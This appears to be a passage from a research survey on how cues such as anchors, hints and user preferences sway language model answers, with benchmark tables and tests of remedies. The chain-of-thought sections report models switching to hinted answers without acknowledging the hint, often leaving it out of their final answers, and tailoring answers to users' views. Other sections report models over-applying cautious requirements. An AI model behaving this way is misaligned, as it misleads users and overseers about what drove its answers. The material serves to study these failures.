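selectivity = P(cautious action | requirement applies) − P(cautious action | requirement removed)

balanced accuracy = (1 + selectivity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions. A model that always answers "drive" gets every question right when the requirement applies, but its selectivity is 1 − 1, or 0, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

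Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action in 100% of trials when the requirement applied and in 18% when it did not, for a selectivity of 0.82. After the edit, it usually switched to the easy action in 81 scenarios. Its mistakes were concentrated in the other 19, where it usually stayed with the cautious action. In those 19, its correct answer to the first version did not depend on the fact that made it correct.

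| | Cautious action, requirement applies | Cautious action, requirement removed | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
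| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

The first column of figures is the accuracy that an ordinary, unpaired test would report. It exceeds balanced accuracy by an amount that depends on two kinds of error:

accuracy − balanced accuracy = (rate of over-applied requirements − rate of missed requirements) / 2

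GPT-5.4 over-applied the requirement in 31% of trials and missed it in 8%, so ordinary accuracy overstates its performance by about 11 points. Ordinary accuracy overstates the performance of each of the ten models by at least 4 points.

Paired scoring also changes the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first place to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth. The order near the top is uncertain, though, because the confidence intervals of the leading models overlap considerably.

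Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The comparison favours the raters, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. They required four of five raters to agree on each version, which guarantees the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. Only six of the nine models are clearly less selective, because the confidence intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the raters' score of 0.867.

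Models over-applied requirements of every kind at similar rates, between 19% and 28%, but the requirements they missed were mostly presence requirements, such as having the car at the car wash. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of trials on presence questions, but was always right on the other kinds when the requirement applied. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that preferred driving at every distance in the earlier sweep, was right in 48% of trials on presence questions.

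Another version of each question tests why some models missed the requirement by stating it outright, for example by adding that "the couch is far too heavy to carry". This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch's fabric, made almost no difference. Llama 4 Scout could therefore usually act on the requirement when it was stated, and its main difficulty was inferring it.

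High selectivity shows that a model's answer depends on the relevant fact, but it doesn't prove that the model reasoned. A model that merely associates couches with vans would also pass the couch-and-lamp pair. Passing several pairs with different objects makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Tests of remedies also need pairs of questions in which the requirement applies to only one. In one experiment, researchers told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy hardly changed when the requirement applied, so an ordinary test with only those questions would have shown no harm. But it chose the cautious action 31 percentage points more often when the requirement did not apply, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

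The grader can introduce the same error. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 about the original requirement and had it grade answers to the edited questions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It graded all of them correctly when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

### Dividing the effect among parts of the prompt

Low certainty on the control prompt is a sign that an answer may change, but it doesn't show what would change it. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a prompt contributes to an answer. *Anchors in the Machine* uses Banzhaf values, a measure from voting theory. To calculate them, a program removes parts of the prompt in every possible combination and records how the log-probability of an answer changes.

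Suppose a prompt consists of a sentence containing the anchor 65 and a question about the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. The table gives invented log-probabilities for the answer "65%".

| Parts in the prompt | Log-probability of "65%" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −7.0 |
| Anchor sentence | −5.0 |
| Question | −4.5 |
| Both | −3.5 |

The anchor sentence adds 2.0 to the answer's log-probability when the question is missing and 1.0 when the question is present, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 1.5. An increase of 1.5 makes the answer about 4.5 times as likely. The question adds 2.5 without the anchor sentence and 1.5 with it, so its value is 2.0. The two values add up to 3.5, the whole change from the empty prompt to the full one.

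For a prompt with n parts, the formula is

Banzhaf value of the anchor = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with the anchor) − v(S)]

Here v is the log-probability of the answer, and the sum runs over every set S of the other parts. The study divides each prompt into four parts: an opening scene, a question about whether the quantity is higher or lower, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. This makes 16 combinations, few enough to calculate the Banzhaf values exactly. With more than two parts, these values may not add up to the whole change.

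The study covers six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, and ten combinations of question and anchors. The average estimate was higher after the high anchor in 58 of the 60 cases. The Banzhaf values were less consistent. GPT-Neo-125M's estimate was higher after the high anchor in all ten cases, but in eight of them the high anchor had a lower average Banzhaf value than the low one.

This apparent conflict may arise because the study averages each anchor's Banzhaf values over all 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%. Suppose there were only two answers, 10% and 65%, and each anchor added 1 to the log-probability of its own number and 0 to the other. Both averages would be 0.5, so their difference would be zero even though each anchor pulls the estimate towards itself. We therefore cannot tell from the difference between the averages which way the estimate moved.

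The study's overall measure, the Anchoring Bias Sensitivity Score, inherits this problem. For each case it calculates

score = r × [w₁ × (change in estimate / 100) + w₂ × tanh(change in average Banzhaf value)] + 0.15c

The weights w₁ and w₂ range from 0 to 1 and are larger when statistical test results are stronger. The value r reflects further tests and ranges from 0.5 to 1. The last term is larger when the two changes agree, since c is 1 if they clearly have the same direction, −1 if they clearly conflict and 0 otherwise. The function tanh keeps the second change between −1 and 1.

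Dividing the change in the estimate by 100 gives it little influence on the total score. A shift of 21 percentage points adds at most 0.21, but a modest change of 0.68 in the average Banzhaf value can add 0.59. As a result, Phi-2 ranks second with a total score of 5.89, although anchors moved its estimates by only about 6 points on average. Falcon-RW-1B ranks fifth with 1.32, although its estimates moved by about 21 points. The score is therefore a poor guide to which models anchor most, and the change in the estimate is a better one.

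Attribution works best as a follow-up, after a comparison with a control prompt has shown that the answer shifted. It requires access to log-probabilities and relies on unnatural prompts, since half of the combinations leave out the request for an estimate. Like selectivity, it measures how the output depends on the input, not what happens inside the model.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

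Some default answers are hard to test with pairs because no single feature of the prompt seems to cause them. When GPT-4o has to pick a random digit, for example, it picks 7 about 70% of the time. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked models the same question in 30 separate conversations and then 30 times within one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. In the single conversation, GPT-4o picked 7 only about 10% of the time. The B-score is the difference between these two rates:

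B-score(a) = P(a in separate conversations) − P(a within one conversation)

The score for the digit 7 is 0.70 − 0.10, or 0.60. A negative score means that the model picks an answer less often when it cannot see its history than when it can.

The researchers tested eight models on nine topics, with four kinds of question about each. They averaged the B-score of each model's favourite answer, but on factual questions they included only favourites that were wrong. The average was 0.41 for random choices, 0.27 for opinions, 0.15 for hard factual questions and 0.06 for easy ones.

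The score can distinguish two response patterns that look alike in separate conversations. In separate conversations, GPT-4o favoured Biden over Trump both when Vo and colleagues asked for its vote and when they asked it to choose one of the two at random. Within a single conversation, it kept voting for Biden but chose each name about half the time when asked to choose at random. The researchers interpret the consistent votes as a real preference and the uneven random choices as a bias that the model can correct.

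A score near zero is ambiguous, because the model may be repeating a correct answer, a preferred one or a mistake, or it may have chosen evenly from the start. An even spread of answers also doesn't show that the model has learned to choose at random. It could be avoiding digits that are already in the conversation, in which case its first answer would still usually be 7.

Repeating a question may itself be a cue. On hard factual questions, GPT-4o's most common answer fell from 68% of its replies to 39% when its previous answers were in its context. The researchers compare this to reflection, but repeating the question may also imply that the user rejects the previous answers.

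Calculating the B-score requires only the model's text, so it works with any chatbot, but it takes 60 answers per question. Vo and colleagues used it to filter out answers with high scores. On their own questions, this made decisions to accept or reject an answer more accurate by an average of 9.3 percentage points. On three standard sets of questions, adding the B-score to a filter that already counted how often an answer recurred across separate conversations improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 points for four models. The B-score would probably also miss an ordinary anchor, since the same number would be present in both conditions.

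### Reading the chain of thought

A simpler approach would be to read the model's reasoning and look for the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) traces the usual test of this approach to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023, they added cues, such as a suggested answer, to the prompts of earlier models, including GPT-3.5. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

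Researchers first add a cue that suggests an answer and find the questions on which the model switches to that answer. A second model then reads the reasoning given for each switched answer and judges whether it acknowledges the cue's influence. Chua and Evans counted reasoning as acknowledging the influence only if it described how the cue affected the answer, not if it merely repeated the cue.

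One study compared three models trained to reason before answering with similar models that were not. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its influence in 59% of cases and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, in 7%. The rate depended heavily on the cue, and DeepSeek-R1's was 25% when a black square marked the suggested option. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that this had changed its answer.

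Some of the switches had nothing to do with the cue, so the model had no influence to acknowledge. The models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time through ordinary variation, compared with 10% to 30% after a typical cue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight thinking models, using 498 exam questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the hints changed the models' answers to the hinted option 10,276 times. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count explained little of the variation.

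| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the prompt list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor's hint, the rate was 53.9% when the main judge checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, but 97.3% under a second method that counted any matching phrase, such as "the professor said". Models therefore nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge often found no sign that their reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

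Estimates for a single model vary just as much, so no single percentage describes how openly it reports its influences. For DeepSeek-R1, Chua and Evans found 59% with the professor hint alone. Young measured 74.8% across several hints and cites an earlier figure of 39% from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, and the judges and possibly the model versions also differed.

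A user who reads only the final answer would rarely learn that the model was given a hint. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but some of the omissions may be ordinary brevity, since final answers are much shorter than the reasoning.

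### Cues outside the user's message

Models that work as agents also get information from emails, notes and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The cue came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had supposedly used. It either summarized the preference plainly or gave raw material, such as a browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

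They checked whether the reasoning explicitly stated a decision to tailor the answer, rather than just mentioning the user's preference. A model can note that a user is sceptical of experts, then argue the sceptical side throughout without stating that it is doing so for the user's benefit. All 15 models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

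Part of this gap may reflect weaker influence from the cue rather than less open reasoning. Each scenario had two sides, so a model that ignored the cue would agree with the user's preference half the time. Across the four conditions, the answers agreed with it 43% to 58% of the time, and agreement was lowest when tools returned raw material. Gema and colleagues included only cases in which the model had been noncommittal without the cue, but some of the agreement could still be coincidence. In those cases, the model would have made no decision to follow the cue, so its reasoning would have none to record.

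A more practical test is whether the reasoning helps someone detect a tailored answer. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each answer in transcripts from eight models was tailored to the user. With the reasoning included, it scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning raised this rate by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and had no detectable benefit when the cue came from a tool. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained slightly more from the reasoning, 2.0 to 2.7 points in every condition.

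### When an unmentioned cue is an omission

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these tests count incomplete explanations as false ones. A model's calculation involves far more than a few sentences can describe, so every chain of thought leaves something out, but the reasoning it gives may still have produced the answer.

To test whether models relied on their written reasoning, one study took chains of thought that failed to mention an influential hint and replaced each with three dots. In many of the tests, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one, 60% did. Where the answer changed, the model had relied on what it wrote. The hint may have shaped the reasoning, which then led to the answer.

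They also sampled each question many times and calculated the chance of finding at least one chain of thought that mentioned the hint. If c of n samples mention it, the chance of finding one among k samples is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 samples, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B when the hint came from a professor. It stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was a black square or hidden data. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that some omissions are a matter of limited space, while others may be more systematic.

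This measure can be high even when few samples mention the hint. If 4 of 32 samples mention it, a random 16 of those 32 will include at least one mention 95% of the time, but a user who reads a single reply has a 12.5% chance of seeing one.

Their objection weakens the claim that models invent their reasoning after choosing an answer. It does less to support using the chain of thought to detect a cue's influence, because a model may not mention a cue that affected its answer. A mention is useful evidence of influence, but its absence tells us little. Comparing the answer with one from a fresh copy of the model that never sees the cue doesn't depend on what the model discloses.

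### Who decides what should be irrelevant?

Every paired test relies on a judgement about what should affect the answer. In CORE-100, the raters made that judgement, and the researchers dropped scenarios whose requirement was open to dispute. These depended on questions such as whether a jewellery shop would replace a watch battery (many do), whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool, and whether an urgent-care clinic treats simple fractures. People also ask models about such uncertain cases, and a benchmark that excludes them cannot measure how well models handle them.

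The tests with hints have a similar difficulty. The professor in Young's test was always wrong, but the models couldn't know that, so switching to the professor's answer may have been sensible. Gema and colleagues count both a user's expertise and their political leaning as preference cues. Most people would want a simpler explanation for a novice than for an expert, but whether political leaning should change the answer is much more controversial.

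A pair of prompts can still establish that an answer depends on a particular fact, but this objection means that calling the dependence a mistake requires a further argument. That argument is easy to make for a slot machine number or the letter beside an option, and harder for a specialist's opinion. Two models could give opposite advice about the watch battery and both be reasoning well.

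## Reasoning first, instructions to ignore a cue, and hiding the cue

People who use a model usually cannot retrain it, but they can make it reason before answering, tell it to ignore a cue, or keep the cue out of the text it answers from. Researchers have tested all three, and hiding the cue works best by a wide margin, provided someone can identify what to hide.

### Six remedies on SynAnchors

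Huang and colleagues tried six remedies for anchoring on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four of the remedies add text to the conversation:

- A line of advice tells the model to interpret the question carefully and "think cautiously".
- A background fact gives relevant information without revealing the answer. For a question about how much plastic packaging British homes throw away, it states that the UK has about 27.8 million households.
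- A request for revision asks the model to rethink its answer and give a more accurate one.
- A longer prompt asks the model how it would judge the quantity if it had no reference value. The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning to set its own standard, then gives a final answer.

The fifth remedy, layer-contrast decoding (DoLa), changes how the program picks tokens. It compares the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. The researchers tried it with a low and a high range of earlier layers. The sixth, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights by training it on conversations free of anchoring. The table shows the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

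| Remedy | Llama, two-step | Llama, one-step | Llama, all | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, one-step | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Advice to think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Revision | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Own standard first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
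| Layer contrast, low | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Layer contrast, high | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |

Advice to think carefully slightly raised the overall share of questions on which both models showed anchoring. The background facts increased anchoring the most, more than doubling the share of one-step questions on which Llama showed it, possibly because such facts often contain numbers that can act as additional anchors. Revision increased Qwen's anchoring on the two-step questions, perhaps because the anchor is still in the conversation when the model revises its answer.

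Setting a standard first was the only remedy that helped Llama substantially. Judging from the percentages, the number of anchored questions fell from 34 of 98 to 24 of 97. All of the improvement came from the two-step questions, where the count fell from 23 to 11, while the one-step count rose from 11 to 13. Qwen showed anchoring on 40 questions both with and without the remedy, because it anchored on six fewer two-step questions but six more one-step questions. The prompt warns against accepting "any given initial reference value". That phrase fits the anchor in a two-step question well, but it might also lead a model to treat a slot machine result as a reference value when it would otherwise have ignored it.

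Layer-contrast decoding slightly lowered the average anchor index on two-step questions in both models, but it raised Llama's overall share of anchored questions. Huang and colleagues had traced anchoring to the early layers, but knowing roughly where an anchor acts was not enough to remove its effect. The method should have worked well on Llama if anchoring were confined to those layers.

Fine-tuning reduced anchoring only on one-step questions. The published figures probably understate its effect, because the researchers tested the fine-tuned models only on questions held out from training and used the results from before fine-tuning for the rest.

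### Does reasoning dilute a cue or justify it?

Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning dilutes an anchor by adding other information to the context. They used another model to check whether DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor, and found fewer mentions on questions where DeepSeek-R1 showed little anchoring. This fits their argument, but it could also be because a model with little information about a quantity may be more likely to discuss the anchor, and its answer is easier to move. The reasoning may also mention an anchor only to reject it, and it often leaves out cues that did influence the answer.

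The opposing argument is that a cue can also influence the reasoning. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one are 0.5 without an anchor, and the anchor lowers them by 1, to −0.5. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.62 to 0.38. Now suppose the model first writes down three considerations, each worth 0.4:

| | Without the anchor | With the anchor | Shift in probability |
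|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| All three considerations favour the right answer | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| The anchor turns all three towards the wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

In the second row, reasoning leaves the anchor's effect on the log-odds at 1 but makes the answer more certain, so the probabilities move less. In the third row, the anchor determines which considerations the model writes down, and reasoning greatly increases the shift. The third row resembles Strack and Mussweiler's account of anchoring in people, in which comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits the anchor.

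Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, give an example of reasoning that carries a cue into the answer. They asked Llama-2-70B-chat how many sweets Mary has if she starts with three times as many as Megan, who has five, and then adds ten more. The answer is 25, but the problem also included the irrelevant sentence "Max has 1000 more books than Mary". In its written reasoning, the model put the 1,000 into its equation and arrived at 328.

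The effect of reasoning therefore varies with the task. Reasoning usually reduces order effects when one option is clearly right. In the price negotiations, the thinking model QwQ resisted a high opening offer better than its non-thinking counterpart, but o1 did so only after a warning.

### Telling a model to ignore a prediction

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun tested remedies on 12 forecasting questions, such as the temperature in Ottawa on the coming Sunday. Each prompt gave a relevant fact, such as last Sunday's temperature of 68°F, and a prediction from a forecasting game. In one version, Tom predicted 60°F, and in the other, Sally predicted 76°F. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

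The table shows how far the answers followed the predictions. Each figure is the gap between a model's average answers to the two versions of a question, divided by the gap between the two predictions. The figures are averages over the 12 questions, calculated from the published results for each.

| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Think step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
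| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the remedies clearly helped. With only 12 questions, the differences between the remedies are too small to rank them, and a remedy's effect varied from question to question. When GPT-4o was told to ignore the prediction, its figure fell from 0.34 to 0.16 on one question and rose from 0.31 to 0.63 on another.

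Following an expert's forecast can be sensible, unless the user has asked the model to ignore it. But the instruction may have made the forecast harder to ignore by attributing it to "a PTF expert" (PTF is the name of the game), which could have given it more authority.

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. On one question, its average answer was 68.0 with neither prediction and 68.5 with both. With only one, it was 60.9 or 75.7, depending on which one it saw, even when the model reasoned step by step. The answer with both predictions was similarly close to the original answer on eight of the 12 questions, and in all eight, one prediction was above the original answer and the other below it.

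On the other four questions, both predictions pulled the answer in the same direction, and giving both did not bring it back to the original answer. In one case, GPT-4 answered 6.0 with neither prediction, 9.0 with one, 11.7 with the other, and 10.0 with both. Combining hints therefore helps when their errors cancel out, but it does not make the model less sensitive to each hint. A user would already need a good idea of the answer to reliably choose hints that balance each other.

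### A template for the car wash question

A remedy for the car wash question has to make the model account for the fact that the car has to be there too, because the question has no irrelevant number to ignore. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* tested six system prompts (text that a developer places before the user's message) on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The car wash was 100 metres away, and the model answered 20 times with each prompt.

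| System prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and facts about the user | 30% |
| Role and STAR template | 85% |
| Role, STAR template and facts | 95% |
| Role, STAR template, facts and further context | 100% |

The STAR template, which comes from advice for job interviews, tells the model to describe the situation, the task, the action that achieves the task, and the result. The facts about the user included that she was at home and her car was in the driveway, yet the model still recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials. The charitable reading that the car is already at the car wash therefore cannot explain most of this model's wrong answers.

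The study attributes the template's success to the task step. In all 17 correct replies with the role and template, the model described the task in terms of the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong replies it described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get there, it uses that sentence as input for its recommendation. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not control how the model described the task, so the description may have been a sign that the model had already noticed that the car had to be there.

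After a wrong answer, the researcher asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Nearly all the wrong replies written without the template then changed, compared with two of the four written with the template but without the further context. The study suggests that a structured argument for the wrong answer is harder to abandon, which would be another way for reasoning to justify a default. Four replies are too few to establish this.

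*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* moved the same template into the system prompt of a working product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials with the short prompt. With the long prompt, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials for one user profile and six of 20 for another. The study did not test this newer model without the template, so the template's effect on the 100% result is unknown.

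The proposed explanation is that instructions in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", led the model to answer before it reasoned. In one reply, the model began with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the template, noted that the user has to drive the car there, and ended by recommending driving.

However, that reply came from a separate manual test and doesn't resemble most of the failures. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had only reasoned too late, some of them should have mentioned it later in the reply. The long prompt also included instructions to answer in 30 to 60 words and to play a job candidate, either of which could have cut the reasoning short. The experiment did not vary these instructions separately or move the template elsewhere in the prompt.

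### The same kind of prompt on paired questions

Neither car wash study included a version in which walking is right, such as a trip to buy a gift card, so a template that made the model always recommend driving would have scored just as well. *The Model Says Walk* tested similar prompts on the CORE-100 pairs, where a prompt that only made the model recommend driving would gain nothing. One of the tested prompts told the model to think step by step, another asked it to list the conditions the goal requires, and a third asked it to break the goal into steps or resources, much like the task step in STAR.

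The researchers decided in advance how they would analyze these three prompts on four models, a total of 12 comparisons. The table shows the change in each model's selectivity.

| Model | Step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

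Only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 remained significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. Half of the changes were negative. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions first, its accuracy barely changed in cases where the requirement applied, but it chose the cautious action 4.9 percentage points more often in cases where the requirement was absent, a harm that an unpaired test would have missed.

On HOB, the researchers' larger and less controlled benchmark, listing the conditions made Llama 4 Scout worse on prompts where a hidden requirement applied, the problem the method was supposed to solve. The share of these prompts that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The share across all 500 prompts rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on rewritten prompts without the requirement.

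These results are consistent with the 85% on the car wash question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from 0% on that question, whereas the four models on CORE-100 already chose correctly in 87% to 100% of trials when the requirement applied, so they had less room to improve. The researchers also left the models' reasoning settings at their defaults, so an instruction to think step by step may add little to a thinking model such as DeepSeek R1. Still, a large gain on one question is poor evidence that a prompt helps a model respond to hidden requirements in general.

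### Rewriting the prompt without the cue

Weston and Sukhbaatar removed cues from the prompt with a method they call System 2 Attention. It has two steps:

1. The model rewrites the prompt, keeping the question and the useful context but leaving out opinions or irrelevant text.
2. The model answers from the rewritten prompt alone.

They tested it with Llama-2-70B-chat on 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggested a right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. For example, a user asks which actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds "I think the answer is Johnny Depp", when the correct answer is Keanu Reeves. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows how much of the accuracy lost to the user's opinions each method recovered.

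| Method | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the opinion | 62.8% | 0% |
| Added instruction to answer "in an unbiased way" | 71.7% | 46% |
| Rewritten prompt shown with the original | 74.5% | 61% |
| Rewritten prompt alone | 80.3% | 91% |
| Prompt that never contained the opinion | 82.0% | 100% |

When Weston and Sukhbaatar instead told the model to think step by step, it did worse than when they told it to be unbiased. Telling it to be unbiased helped overall, but the model was still only 38% accurate when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. Showing the original prompt beside the rewritten one removed almost a third of the benefit of rewriting. The user's opinion still affected the answer, even though the model also had a version of the question without it.

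Hiding the opinion also removed the benefit of good suggestions. With the instruction alone, accuracy was 92% when the user suggested the right answer, ten points above the level without an opinion. The rewritten prompt produced no such gain. This counts as successful resistance because the answer did not depend on the suggestion, but a user whose guesses are usually right would get worse answers.

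The method also worked less well when the irrelevant text was harder to recognise. On arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, accuracy rose only from 51.7% to 61.3%. The model has to read the cue to remove it, so it can leave the cue in, delete something it needs, or miscopy a long text. Generating the whole prompt again also takes extra computation.

### Answering as if it did not know

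People who tell a model to ignore a cue assume that it can work out what it would have answered without the cue. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They compared each answer with the model's blinded answer, which is the answer a fresh copy gives when its prompt omits the cue.

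Their first experiment had 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. They wrote each scenario for two genders and four racial groups, which made 520 prompts that were otherwise identical apart from grammar. The blinded version left out race and gender and used "they". For each prompt, they calculated

response = logit(yes) − logit(no)

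The table shows the average absolute difference between the response to the full prompt and the blinded response.

| Prompt | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the responses further from the blinded ones. Asking for the decision the model would have made without knowing the person's race or gender moved them furthest, although this describes the blinded answer exactly. A difference of 1.34 logits changes the odds of "yes" by a factor of about 4, and a difference of 5.46 by a factor of about 235. The largest values for GPT-4.1 are approximate because OpenAI reveals the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens.

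The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups. This is consistent with the table, because the responses for two groups can move closer together while both move further from the blinded response. Suppose the blinded response to a loan application is −1.0, and the model's responses are −0.5 for men and −1.5 for women. The gap between the groups is 1.0, and each response is 0.5 from the blinded one. If an instruction changes the responses to 3.9 and 4.1, the gap shrinks to 0.2, but the responses are now about 5 from the blinded one. The model then treats men and women almost alike, but approves loans that it would have refused without knowing the applicant's gender. Something like this happened in the experiment, where Qwen became more inclined to answer "yes" under all three simple instructions.

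Some of the change may come from the instructions themselves, since a sentence about discrimination could make a model more lenient in any scenario. For Qwen, the researchers also reworded the opening of the reply to match each instruction except the one not to discriminate. However, they kept GPT-4.1's system prompt the same throughout, and its responses followed the same pattern.

Even when a model treated men and women equally on average, an instruction sometimes reversed its bias in a single case. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked to decide as if it did not know the applicant's gender. Qwen favoured women by 0.22 logits there without an instruction, and men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

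The last row of the table comes from a test that resembled System 2 Attention but left the original prompt visible. Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, inserted a correct rewrite as though the model had produced it, and told the model to consider only that text. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the responses were still far from the blinded ones. Both studies suggest that a clean copy of the question is not enough while the cue remains in the context.

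### Asking a copy that never saw the cue

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that let them prompt a fresh copy of themselves and read its reply. The models seldom used it without being told to. Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24% when told to ignore race and gender, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate.

The models' messages to the copy were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore this information, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its messages. Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model described the scenario but omitted the question, as though the copy could read the earlier conversation.

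To test how the models would use a properly blinded answer, the researchers placed a correctly edited scenario and the copy's "Yes" or "No" in the conversation, as if the model had used the tool. Both models usually gave the same answer as the copy. Their responses were closer to the blinded ones than with any instruction alone, and the differences between groups were no longer significant.

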